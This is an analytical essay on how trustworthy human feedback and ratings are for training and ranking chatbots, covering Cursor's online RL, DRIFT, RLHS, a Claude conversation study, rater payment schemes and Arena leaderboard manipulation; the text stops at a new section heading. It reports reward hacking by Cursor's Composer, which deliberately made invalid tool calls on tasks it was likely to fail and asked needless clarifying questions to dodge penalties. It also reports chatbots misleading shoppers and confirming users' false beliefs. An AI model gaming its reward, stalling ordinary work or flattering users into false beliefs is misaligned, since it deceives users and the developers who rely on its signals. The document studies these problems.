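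The BDM procedure guarantees honest bids only when bidders care about nothing except the purchase. The people with the most to gain from a false report may also be the most able to pay for it. Suppose prices range from $0 to $6, and a vendor that has no use for the improvement always bids $6 to make its model look valuable. It buys every time at an average price of $3, so a thousand false reports cost about $3,000, which is little to a company that expects a better ranking to bring in millions. Smaller incentives also distort bids. If a user who values an improvement at $3 gets an outside benefit of 25 cents for every extra dollar they bid, their best bid is $4.50.

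Raising the price would drive away ordinary users long before it stopped such a vendor. But the hotel study suggests that wealth doesn't always decide who cheats. A large chain could afford more fake reviews than the owner of a single hotel, yet Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that small independent owners posted more. In their account, a firm that fakes reviews mainly risks its reputation, and a company with many hotels has more to lose if one of them is caught. A chatbot vendor with a valuable brand might likewise fear exposure more than a $3,000 bill. A site that ranks chatbots could therefore verify who its voters are, without publishing their names, and announce any manipulation it finds.

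## Kept work and later judgement

A payment shows what someone expects an answer to be worth, and a persuasive chatbot can raise that expectation. Using the answer can correct the expectation. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code finds out whether it works, and someone who sends a message the chatbot drafted sees how the recipient reacts. A chatbot developer can then check whether users accepted the answer, complained about it, kept the work or changed their minds.

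### Accepting a suggestion

The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Programmers press the key because they want the code, so politeness and the wish to impress others have little influence on the choice.

Cursor trains Tab on these choices. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example in which the model gets a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when they reject it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

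$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Making a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection.

The model that Cursor released in September 2025 makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose they accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions. In the same amount of work, the new model would make 790 suggestions and they would accept about 303. Acceptances would hardly change, but rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

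Rewarding acceptance also favours easy suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 60% of suggestions that finish a line, which save five seconds each, and 30% of suggestions that write a whole function, which save two minutes each. With the rewards above, the average line suggestion earns 0.35 and saves three seconds, while the average function suggestion earns only 0.05 but saves 36 seconds. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of a suggestion.

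Programmers also accept a suggestion before they know much about it, and may delete half of it a minute later. GitHub, which makes the rival tool Copilot, also counts how much accepted code programmers keep. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports that new models increased the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%. Retained characters are better evidence than acceptance that the code was useful, although the count also rises when suggestions get longer.

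### Training an agent on live use

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company gives Composer to users, turns their reactions into rewards, and can release an updated version about every five hours. In A/B tests, programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

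Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by calling other programs, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor doesn't publish the reward values, but suppose an edit scores 1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 if they remove it, while a question scores 0. On a task with a 40% chance of success, editing scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher even if the request was perfectly clear. Tab's reward also makes doing nothing the safe choice, which suits an autocomplete feature that can't tell what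 the programmer wants, but an agent has to make edits to be useful. Cursor noticed through its own monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who need to get something done are less forgiving. That is plausible when a model asks needless questions, which annoy people immediately, but less so when it writes code with a security hole. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but a programmer may not discover the hole for months.

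### Learning from complaints

*DRIFT* trains models on users' complaints about a chatbot's answers. Its data come from WildChat conversations that GPT-4 labelled for user satisfaction, using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. The labels may therefore inherit some of the biases of thumbs ratings, even for users who never gave one.

The model first trains on 491 conversations in which a user complained and then got an answer they liked. Each later round starts from answers that users complained about. The model reads the complaint and an instruction to improve, and writes a new answer. DPO then trains it to prefer the new answer to the old one. Nobody checks whether the new answer is better, so the method relies on the old one being bad.

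The researchers compared this with SPIN, which does roughly the opposite. It uses answers that satisfied users as good examples and the model's own new answers as bad ones. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after two rounds of each method.

| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
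| The 491 conversations only | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

Learning from complaints worked much better than learning from satisfaction. The answers that satisfied users came from older versions of ChatGPT, and the newer model may have got worse by copying them, so the result doesn't prove that satisfied users are poor judges.

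DRIFT raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about nine points, but by only three after adjusting for length. Most of those three points came from the first 491 conversations. On WildBench, most of the improvement came instead from the later training on complaints.

Hiding the complaint from the model while it wrote the new answer made little difference. The complaints seem to have helped mainly by identifying bad answers and much less by explaining what was wrong with them. This may be why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* had less success on WildBench when it used the content of complaints to write better answers.

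### Code that stays in place

Code that has been in use for weeks has had more chances to fail than code a programmer accepted a minute ago. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer.

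Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI use accounted for an increase of about 46%, though developers chose how much to use it. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

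Meanwhile, people were checking the code less.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The reduction in human review makes the low number of reverted changes hard to interpret. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and colleagues find half of them, so they revert 2% of all changes. If 6% were faulty and colleagues found only a third of them, they would still revert 2%.

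He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. But at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were making 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they couldn't rule out less visible problems, such as code that is harder to maintain.

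Keeping code is also the default because removing it takes work. People put up with mediocre code when replacing it isn't worth the effort. A reverted change is therefore good evidence that someone found a problem, while a kept change is weaker evidence that the code is good.

### From written code to used software

A company may keep code that never ends up in a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study how much of the extra code written with AI reached published software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

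| Measure of output | Level after adopting autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times the previous level |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A developer who judged a coding model by how much of its code people saved would greatly overestimate the increase in finished software.

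Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still have to do. Suppose a release takes 30 hours of coding and 70 hours of planning, review and testing. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, a developer could produce only 1.43 times as many releases in the same time. The gap therefore doesn't show that the extra code was bad.

People who download an app can judge it more independently than the programmer who made it. The programmer may keep working on it because a chatbot praised the idea, but the people downloading it never saw that conversation. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users.

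The researchers measured use by counting downloads or ratings, and they couldn't tell whether the new apps were poor or people hadn't found them. People also have limited time for new apps, so total use might stay the same even if the apps got better. Low use is therefore weak evidence against any single app, but it shows that the increase in code hadn't yet led to a similar increase in software people use.

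### Feeling faster

People can misjudge how much AI helped them even after they have finished the work. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with sixteen experienced developers (discussed in METR, 2026). The developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

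Participants in the trial knew their projects well and had no obvious reason to overstate the tools' benefits. But someone who finishes a task with AI doesn't see how long the same task would have taken without it. The trial is weak evidence about today's much more capable tools, but users of those tools still can't make that comparison.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

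This could hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the results will show no benefit.

The refusals meant giving up METR's pay of $50 an hour, so they are strong evidence that these developers sincerely valued AI. But the developers in the first trial were sincere too, and they were wrong about their speed. Some people may also value AI because it makes work less tiring, which a measure of time doesn't capture.

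In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, while the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The difference may be partly because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR was able to examine public work by two of the people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value, and concluded that both had overstated it.

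Records of people's work have a similar problem if nobody knows how long the tasks would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate this for tasks that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code. The estimates implied that AI had made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The author regards this as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain in productivity was much lower.

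### Ratings in hindsight

A developer can also delay the rating until the person has seen what the answer led to. Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Real consequences can take weeks to appear, so the method simulates a plausible outcome and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

Suppose a shopper needs a laptop that runs a particular program, and no laptop in the shop does. A chatbot that falsely recommends a laptop gets a good rating at first, while a chatbot that tells the truth disappoints. But if the evaluator sees a simulation in which the laptop arrives and the program won't start, they will prefer the honest answer. Their rating now depends on what happened instead of on what the chatbot led them to expect.

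Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Training on immediate ratings could make users more satisfied while leaving them worse off. Models trained on hindsight ratings did more to help people reach their goals, and people in a user study rated them more highly. The researchers argue that hindsight can help even when the simulated outcomes are the AI's own predictions, because the evaluator no longer has to guess the outcome from the chatbot's answer.

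The simulation still has to run long enough to include the consequence that matters. If it ended when the laptop arrived, before the shopper tried the program, the false recommendation would keep its good rating. Waiting for real outcomes has the same limitation, because the user may never see the evidence that would change their mind.

### How people rate conversations that may have misled them

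In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that the government was watching them, declare their partner "toxic", or write a personal message for them to send unchanged.

The researchers used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one to grade the rest from "none" to "severe". When checked against human grades, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions.

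Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. They were also more common when users showed more vulnerability, attachment to Claude or dependence on it. Users often asked Claude to confirm a belief, judge another person or tell them what to do, and then accepted the answer. They mostly weren't resisting pressure from Claude.

A conversation with this potential may do no harm, and a transcript usually doesn't show what the user did next. But some users wrote that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, and appeared to act on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting someone. Others sent a message Claude had drafted and then came back to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of the conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values.

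To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation contained | Share of ratings that were thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own, often with regret | Well below average |
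| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |

The low ratings from users who showed regret are weaker evidence than they seem that people correct their approval once they see the consequences. The researchers identified these conversations partly by expressions of regret, and it isn't surprising that someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" also clicks thumbs-down. The group also excludes people who regretted an action but never returned to say so.

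The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are a more basic problem, because these users would notice the harm only if they realised that the belief was false. Someone whose message upset their sister can see that she is upset, but someone who wrongly believes that a colleague is spying on them may see each friendly question from that colleague as further proof. Waiting a month before asking for a rating might make them even more grateful to the chatbot.

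Later ratings could therefore teach a model to cause harm that people don't notice. Suppose a chatbot writes hurtful messages for 100 users and confirms false suspicions for another 100, and everyone approves at first. A month later, 60 people in the first group have withdrawn their approval because their message backfired, but only five in the second have withdrawn theirs after discovering that their suspicion was false. The hurtful messages now have 40% approval and the confirmed suspicions 95%. If honest answers have 85%, training on the later ratings would stop the chatbot writing hurtful messages but would still reward it for confirming false suspicions.

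Approval that lasts a month is not always genuine endorsement, because genuine endorsement must also last when the user learns more. The same problem affects any method that relies on users to notice harm, whether it counts complaints, deleted work, refunds or regrets. A developer needs to check users' beliefs against another source, such as records or an expert's judgement. This is feasible for a claim about a medicine but much harder for one about a colleague's motives.

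The study can't show that users approved of being misled. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a person might have liked 50 helpful messages and overlooked the one that misled them. The same person might also have rated a more careful answer even higher, but the researchers couldn't see that. Personal conversations might get higher ratings than technical ones for other reasons, but the researchers found a consistent pattern across subjects.

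In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude. Users may also have left fewer ratings complaining about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would have raised the share of rated conversations that were personal.

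The researchers also tested whether a reward model would score such answers more highly. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw them out, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection neither greatly increased nor greatly reduced the share of answers that could distort a user's judgement. The reward model didn't reproduce the preference seen in users' thumbs ratings, but it didn't reliably correct it either.

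## Rewarding honest reports from paid raters and public voters

A developer can also change what raters gain from a rating without changing how much effort it takes. The BDM procedure does this for monetary bids by making an honest bid the bidder's best choice. Paid comparisons and public votes need different rules because most have no right answer that a developer can check.

### The problem of unseen effort

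A company that pays raters for each comparison can count the comparisons, but it can't see whether the raters read the answers. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principal (here the company) pays for work and the agent (the rater) decides how much effort to put in.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a rater who reads some comparisons carefully and chooses at random for the rest. This is harder to catch than labeling a photo of a cat as a dog, because people may reasonably differ over two answers to the same question. If 80% of careful readers prefer answer A, choosing B doesn't show that a rater was careless, since one careful reader in five would choose it too.

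If raters answer 30% of comparisons at random, measured support for option A falls from 80% to 71%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

### Golden questions

Golden questions are items with known answers that a company mixes in with the ordinary work. Raters who get enough of them right earn a bonus.

Suppose a rater values the effort of reading every comparison in a job at $20, and the effort of reading half of them at $10. Raters get 95% of golden questions right when they read them and 50% when they guess at random. The bonus is $30, and the pass mark is 80%. The table shows what raters gain on top of their base pay, after subtracting the value of their effort.

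| Share of comparisons read | Chance of bonus with 10 golden questions | Net gain | Chance of bonus with 100 golden questions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.8% | $9.65 | Almost 100% | $10.00 |
| 90% | 93.8% | $10.14 | Almost 100% | $11.99 |
| 80% | 84.5% | $9.36 | 96.4% | $12.93 |
| 50% | 45.2% | $3.56 | 5.5% | −$8.35 |
| 0% | 5.5% | $1.64 | Almost 0% | $0.00 |

The longer test more reliably exposes raters who read half the comparisons or none. But it also makes the result more predictable, so a rater who is fairly sure of passing has less reason to read the rest. Of the options in the table, reading 90% pays best with ten golden questions, and reading 80% pays best with 100. The company can raise the pass mark, but raters will again aim to clear it by a small margin.

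Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this response makes golden questions much less effective than ordinary statistics would suggest. If raters' effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. When raters adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. Raters in the model dislike risky pay, so the company has to pay them more to accept this uncertainty.

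*How Humans Help LLMs* compares the bonus with proportional pay, which rises steadily with measured quality. Under proportional pay, the company's shortfall, compared with a world in which it could see effort directly, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. No other pay scheme can improve on that rate. If these long-run rates held for small numbers of checks, going from 25 to 100 would reduce the shortfall by about 58% with a bonus and 75% with proportional pay. Under proportional pay, each further correct answer earns the same amount, so raters have no pass mark at which to stop trying.

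Golden questions must look like the rest of the work and have answers that nearly everyone who reads the questions would agree on. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using an existing reward model to find comparisons with a clear winner. In most of the six datasets, the model they tested matched people's choices more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest.

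They then tried such questions on 90 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. For comparison, they used a standard attention check that tells people which option to choose. With both kinds of check, workers who passed every one did better on the other comparisons than those who failed any, but the difference was larger with golden questions. This shows that golden questions are good at identifying careful workers, which is easier than making careless workers careful.

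Golden questions also test raters only on easy cases. A rater may spot a nonsensical answer every time and still prefer flattery when two answers are close. If the reward model that selected the questions has learned to favour agreeable answers, the company may pay raters to do the same. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could check the selection, which would help if the experts don't share the bias.

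### Paying raters to predict each other

When a company has no known answers, it can compare raters with each other. But if it pays them whenever they agree, raters can earn more by hiding a minority opinion. Suppose that when one careful rater prefers A, another has an 80% chance of preferring A, and that when the first prefers B, the chance is still 60%. A rater who prefers B would then do better to report A.

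Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects for this. It treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say and pays the rater by how accurate the forecast is. In this example, a report of A counts as a forecast that the other rater will choose A with probability 0.8, and a report of B counts as a forecast that they will choose A with probability 0.6. The payment is $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. A rater who reports A gets 96 cents if the other rater chooses A and 36 cents if they choose B. A rater who reports B gets 84 cents if the other rater chooses A and 64 cents if they choose B.

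| Average payment if the other rater is honest | Reports A | Reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers A | 84 cents | 80 cents |
| Rater prefers B | 72 cents | 76 cents |
| Rater hasn't read the answers | 81 cents | 79 cents |

Both kinds of careful rater earn the most by reporting honestly, even though the company never learns which answer is better. But three-quarters of careful raters prefer A in this example, so honest readers earn 82 cents on average, only one cent more than someone who always reports A without reading. If the effort of reading is worth ten cents to a rater, the company has to multiply all the payments by more than ten to make reading worthwhile.

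Raters can also do better by all giving the same uninformative answer. If everyone always reports A, everyone gets 96 cents for no work. They don't need to conspire, because once a rater expects the others to report A, reporting A pays the most.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) addressed this problem by rewarding two raters for agreeing on the same comparison and subtracting the rate at which their answers to different comparisons agree. If everyone always reports A, the two rates are equal and nobody earns anything. Honest raters in the example agree 70% of the time on the same comparison and 62.5% of the time on different ones, so they are rewarded for the difference of 7.5 percentage points.

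But suppose all raters pick the longer answer, which appears on the left half the time. Their choices would match every time on shared comparisons and half the time on different ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. They would earn far more than honest raters without reading anything. The same would happen if they all picked the answer with more emoji or the friendlier opening. The rule rewards whatever raters have in common, and they can agree more easily on an obvious surface feature than on quality.

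In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. These choices are separate, since a rater may read carefully and still lie, or answer honestly without having read much. They define three properties that a good payment rule should have, including one called "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", and propose a rule based on agreement between raters. They hope to prove that the rule has all three properties, so it isn't yet a solution.

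### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the company to know in advance how one rater's opinion relates to another's. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec avoids this requirement by having each rater give their own answer and estimate what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the raters predicted.

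If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of raters who give answer $k$ and $\bar{y}_k$ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric average), everyone who gives that answer scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

Raters also earn points for the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them a reason to make those honestly.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A and 30 choose B. As in the previous example, those who prefer A expect 20% of others to choose B, and those who prefer B expect 40%. The average prediction for B is about 25%, less than the actual 30%, so B is surprisingly common and scores 0.20. The average prediction for A is about 73%, slightly more than the actual 70%, so A scores −0.05. The minority answer scores higher, which could not happen under a rule that simply paid raters for agreeing with others.

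Honesty is the best strategy because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who prefers B therefore expects B to be more popular than the other raters realise, and sees it as the answer most likely to be chosen more often than predicted.

The rule also discourages the lazy consensus. If everyone chose A and predicted that everyone would, choosing A would score zero, while the honest raters in the example average about 0.03. But the rule is expensive to use for training data because it needs many raters for each comparison, where most datasets have only one, and every rater has to answer a second question.

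The rule also cannot distinguish a considered judgement from a superficial one that varies between people in the same way. Raters who report which answer feels friendlier, and predict what others will feel, can score as well as raters who checked the facts. A rater whom the model has misled gets the full reward for honestly reporting a mistaken opinion.

### When raters care about the resulting model

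These payment rules assume that raters care about money and effort but not about what the company does with their answers. A rater who wants the model to behave a certain way may give up a few cents to influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines whether a training method could be strategyproof, meaning that honesty is the best strategy for such raters, without paying them.

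Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 200, 250, 300 and 400 words, and the developer trains the model to write answers of the average length, 250 words. The rater who wants 400 can get it by claiming to want 1,150. If the developer used the median instead, the length would also be 250 words, but exaggerating would not change it. That rater could move the median only by asking for fewer than 250 words, which would make the result worse for them.

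The paper's proof uses a subtler manipulation. One rater disagrees strongly with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone. This gives the rater a lot of influence over the features that do matter.

Preventing manipulation can make the model worse. If three raters want 100 words and two want 400, the median is 100 and the average is 220. If each rater's loss is the squared gap between the length they want and the length they get, the total loss is two-thirds larger with the median than with the average. More generally, the paper proves that with $k$ raters, a fully strategyproof method can be limited in the worst case to $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit.

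The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. The theorem implies that a fully strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of method can give a bad result, because all the other raters may disagree with the one it follows, or everyone may dislike both options.

The researchers propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and optimizes for the worst case consistent with the data. If training can adjust each feature independently, the method is approximately strategyproof, and its result approaches the best possible model as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. However, adding raters requires many more comparisons from each one. Going from 10 to 40 raters halves one part of the error bound, but another part quadruples unless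 each rater also makes 16 times as many comparisons.

Most hired raters probably care more about their pay than about the model, so a developer may not want to give up much quality to stop them from manipulating it. Manipulation is a more serious concern for public leaderboards, where companies have a direct interest in the result.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Visitors to Arena, the best-known leaderboard, write their own prompts and vote before learning which two models they are comparing. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the names count towards the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like.

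Hiding the models' names makes honest voting easier without payment, since fans can't easily favour a model when they don't know which answer it wrote. But Arena gives voters no particular reason to read carefully, and models can gain votes by making a good first impression.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes and converts the results to a scale like the one used to rank chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups. The formula accounts for the strength of a model's opponents, so a model can't rise just by facing weak ones.

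The formula can also adjust for style. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, added terms for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The formula estimates how much each feature attracts votes and removes that advantage from the scores. This directly addresses the problem of raters who all reward the same surface feature, but only for features that somebody has thought to measure.

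### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 model came second on the LMArena leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that when Meta released the public version, users noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version they had voted for. Meta had labelled the leaderboard version as experimental, but many people had assumed it was the model they would get.

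Willison (2025) quotes the site's response that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version and promised to change its rules.

This could have happened without any dishonest votes. Voters may well have preferred the lively answers they saw, so neither a truth serum nor a strategyproof voting rule would have changed the result. The ranking was misleading because it was for a model the public couldn't use.

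### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 unnamed models on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the best.

This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. If the random error in each version's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

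Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. (Elsewhere the paper gives the gain as about 50 points from 20 versions.) Arena said the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

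Arena is right that new votes remove the luck, but real differences in how much voters like each version remain. Arena sees testing many versions as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is true if votes measure quality. If voters also reward charm, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to find the most charming one, and more votes won't remove its lead.

Companies can also train their models on data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had received less than a third combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much the model would have gained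 with human voters.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### What Arena has changed

As of October 2026, Arena's rules, titled *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, included some of the paper's five recommendations.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
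|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the company sees the results of private tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, with no published limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such quota |
| Choose models for contests fairly | Usually equal chances, with some adjustments |
| Disclose which models the site has retired | A public list |

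The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. If a company tested a model anonymously, its score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. The new votes correct for lucky scores, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best.

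Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records corrections for biases among honest voters. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models did better when they came from the same company as the model already in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula, as it had done for style.

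In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which uses signals from users such as file downloads, repeated attempts and expressions of disapproval. These signals are harder to give without using the work, but they also need careful scoring. One measure rewarded models for fixing a mistake after the user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September Arena changed the measure to give credit for getting things right the first time.

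### Making manipulation expensive

People can try to cheat on a leaderboard by casting many dishonest votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that this would be cheap on a site with no defences, though Arena has always had some. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) finds that such rankings can still be manipulated.

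The 2025 paper judges defences by how much they add to an attacker's costs. If an attacker needs $N$ votes, each account can cast $m$ of them, an account costs $c_a$ and a vote costs $c_v$, the attacker pays roughly

$$\frac{N}{m}\,c_a + N c_v$$

in addition to any preparation. With 5,000 votes, a limit of 20 votes per account, $2 per account and one cent per vote, that comes to $550. Lowering the limit to ten votes raises it to $1,050.

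Requiring voters to log in with an existing email or social media account is the most promising defence because it meets the single-crossing condition, meaning that it burdens attackers, who need hundreds of accounts, more than honest voters, who already have one. But people who no longer feel anonymous may ask different questions or leave, so the votes could become less representative.

Other defences burden honest voters more. The paper suggests that a site could limit each user to the number of votes a typical user casts, but about half of honest users would then reach the limit. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, costs an attacker very little per vote and interrupts honest voters every time they vote.

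A site can also look for voters whose choices differ suspiciously from other people's. Arena has filtered out voters with anomalous patterns since September 2025. The test in the paper would wrongly flag about 1% of honest voters. If 100 of 100,000 voters were cheating and the test caught them all, it would also flag 999 honest voters, so about nine in ten flagged voters would be innocent. Many of them might just have unusual tastes, and discarding their votes would make voters appear to agree more than they do.

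The test was less effective against attackers who imitated ordinary voters. Adding random errors to the published scores made imitation harder, but also made the leaderboard less accurate. The researchers concede that no defence would stop an attacker with enough money to hire real people. Such an attacker could also easily afford $1,050, so these measures mainly protect a leaderboard from pranksters, fans and small companies.

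## Estimating which ratings to trust

Payment rules and voting defences can improve only the ratings a developer has yet to collect. To decide which existing ratings to trust, a developer can check whether each rater is consistent, infer from raters' choices how carefully they read, or use one trusted signal to estimate how reliable the others are.

### Answers without opinions

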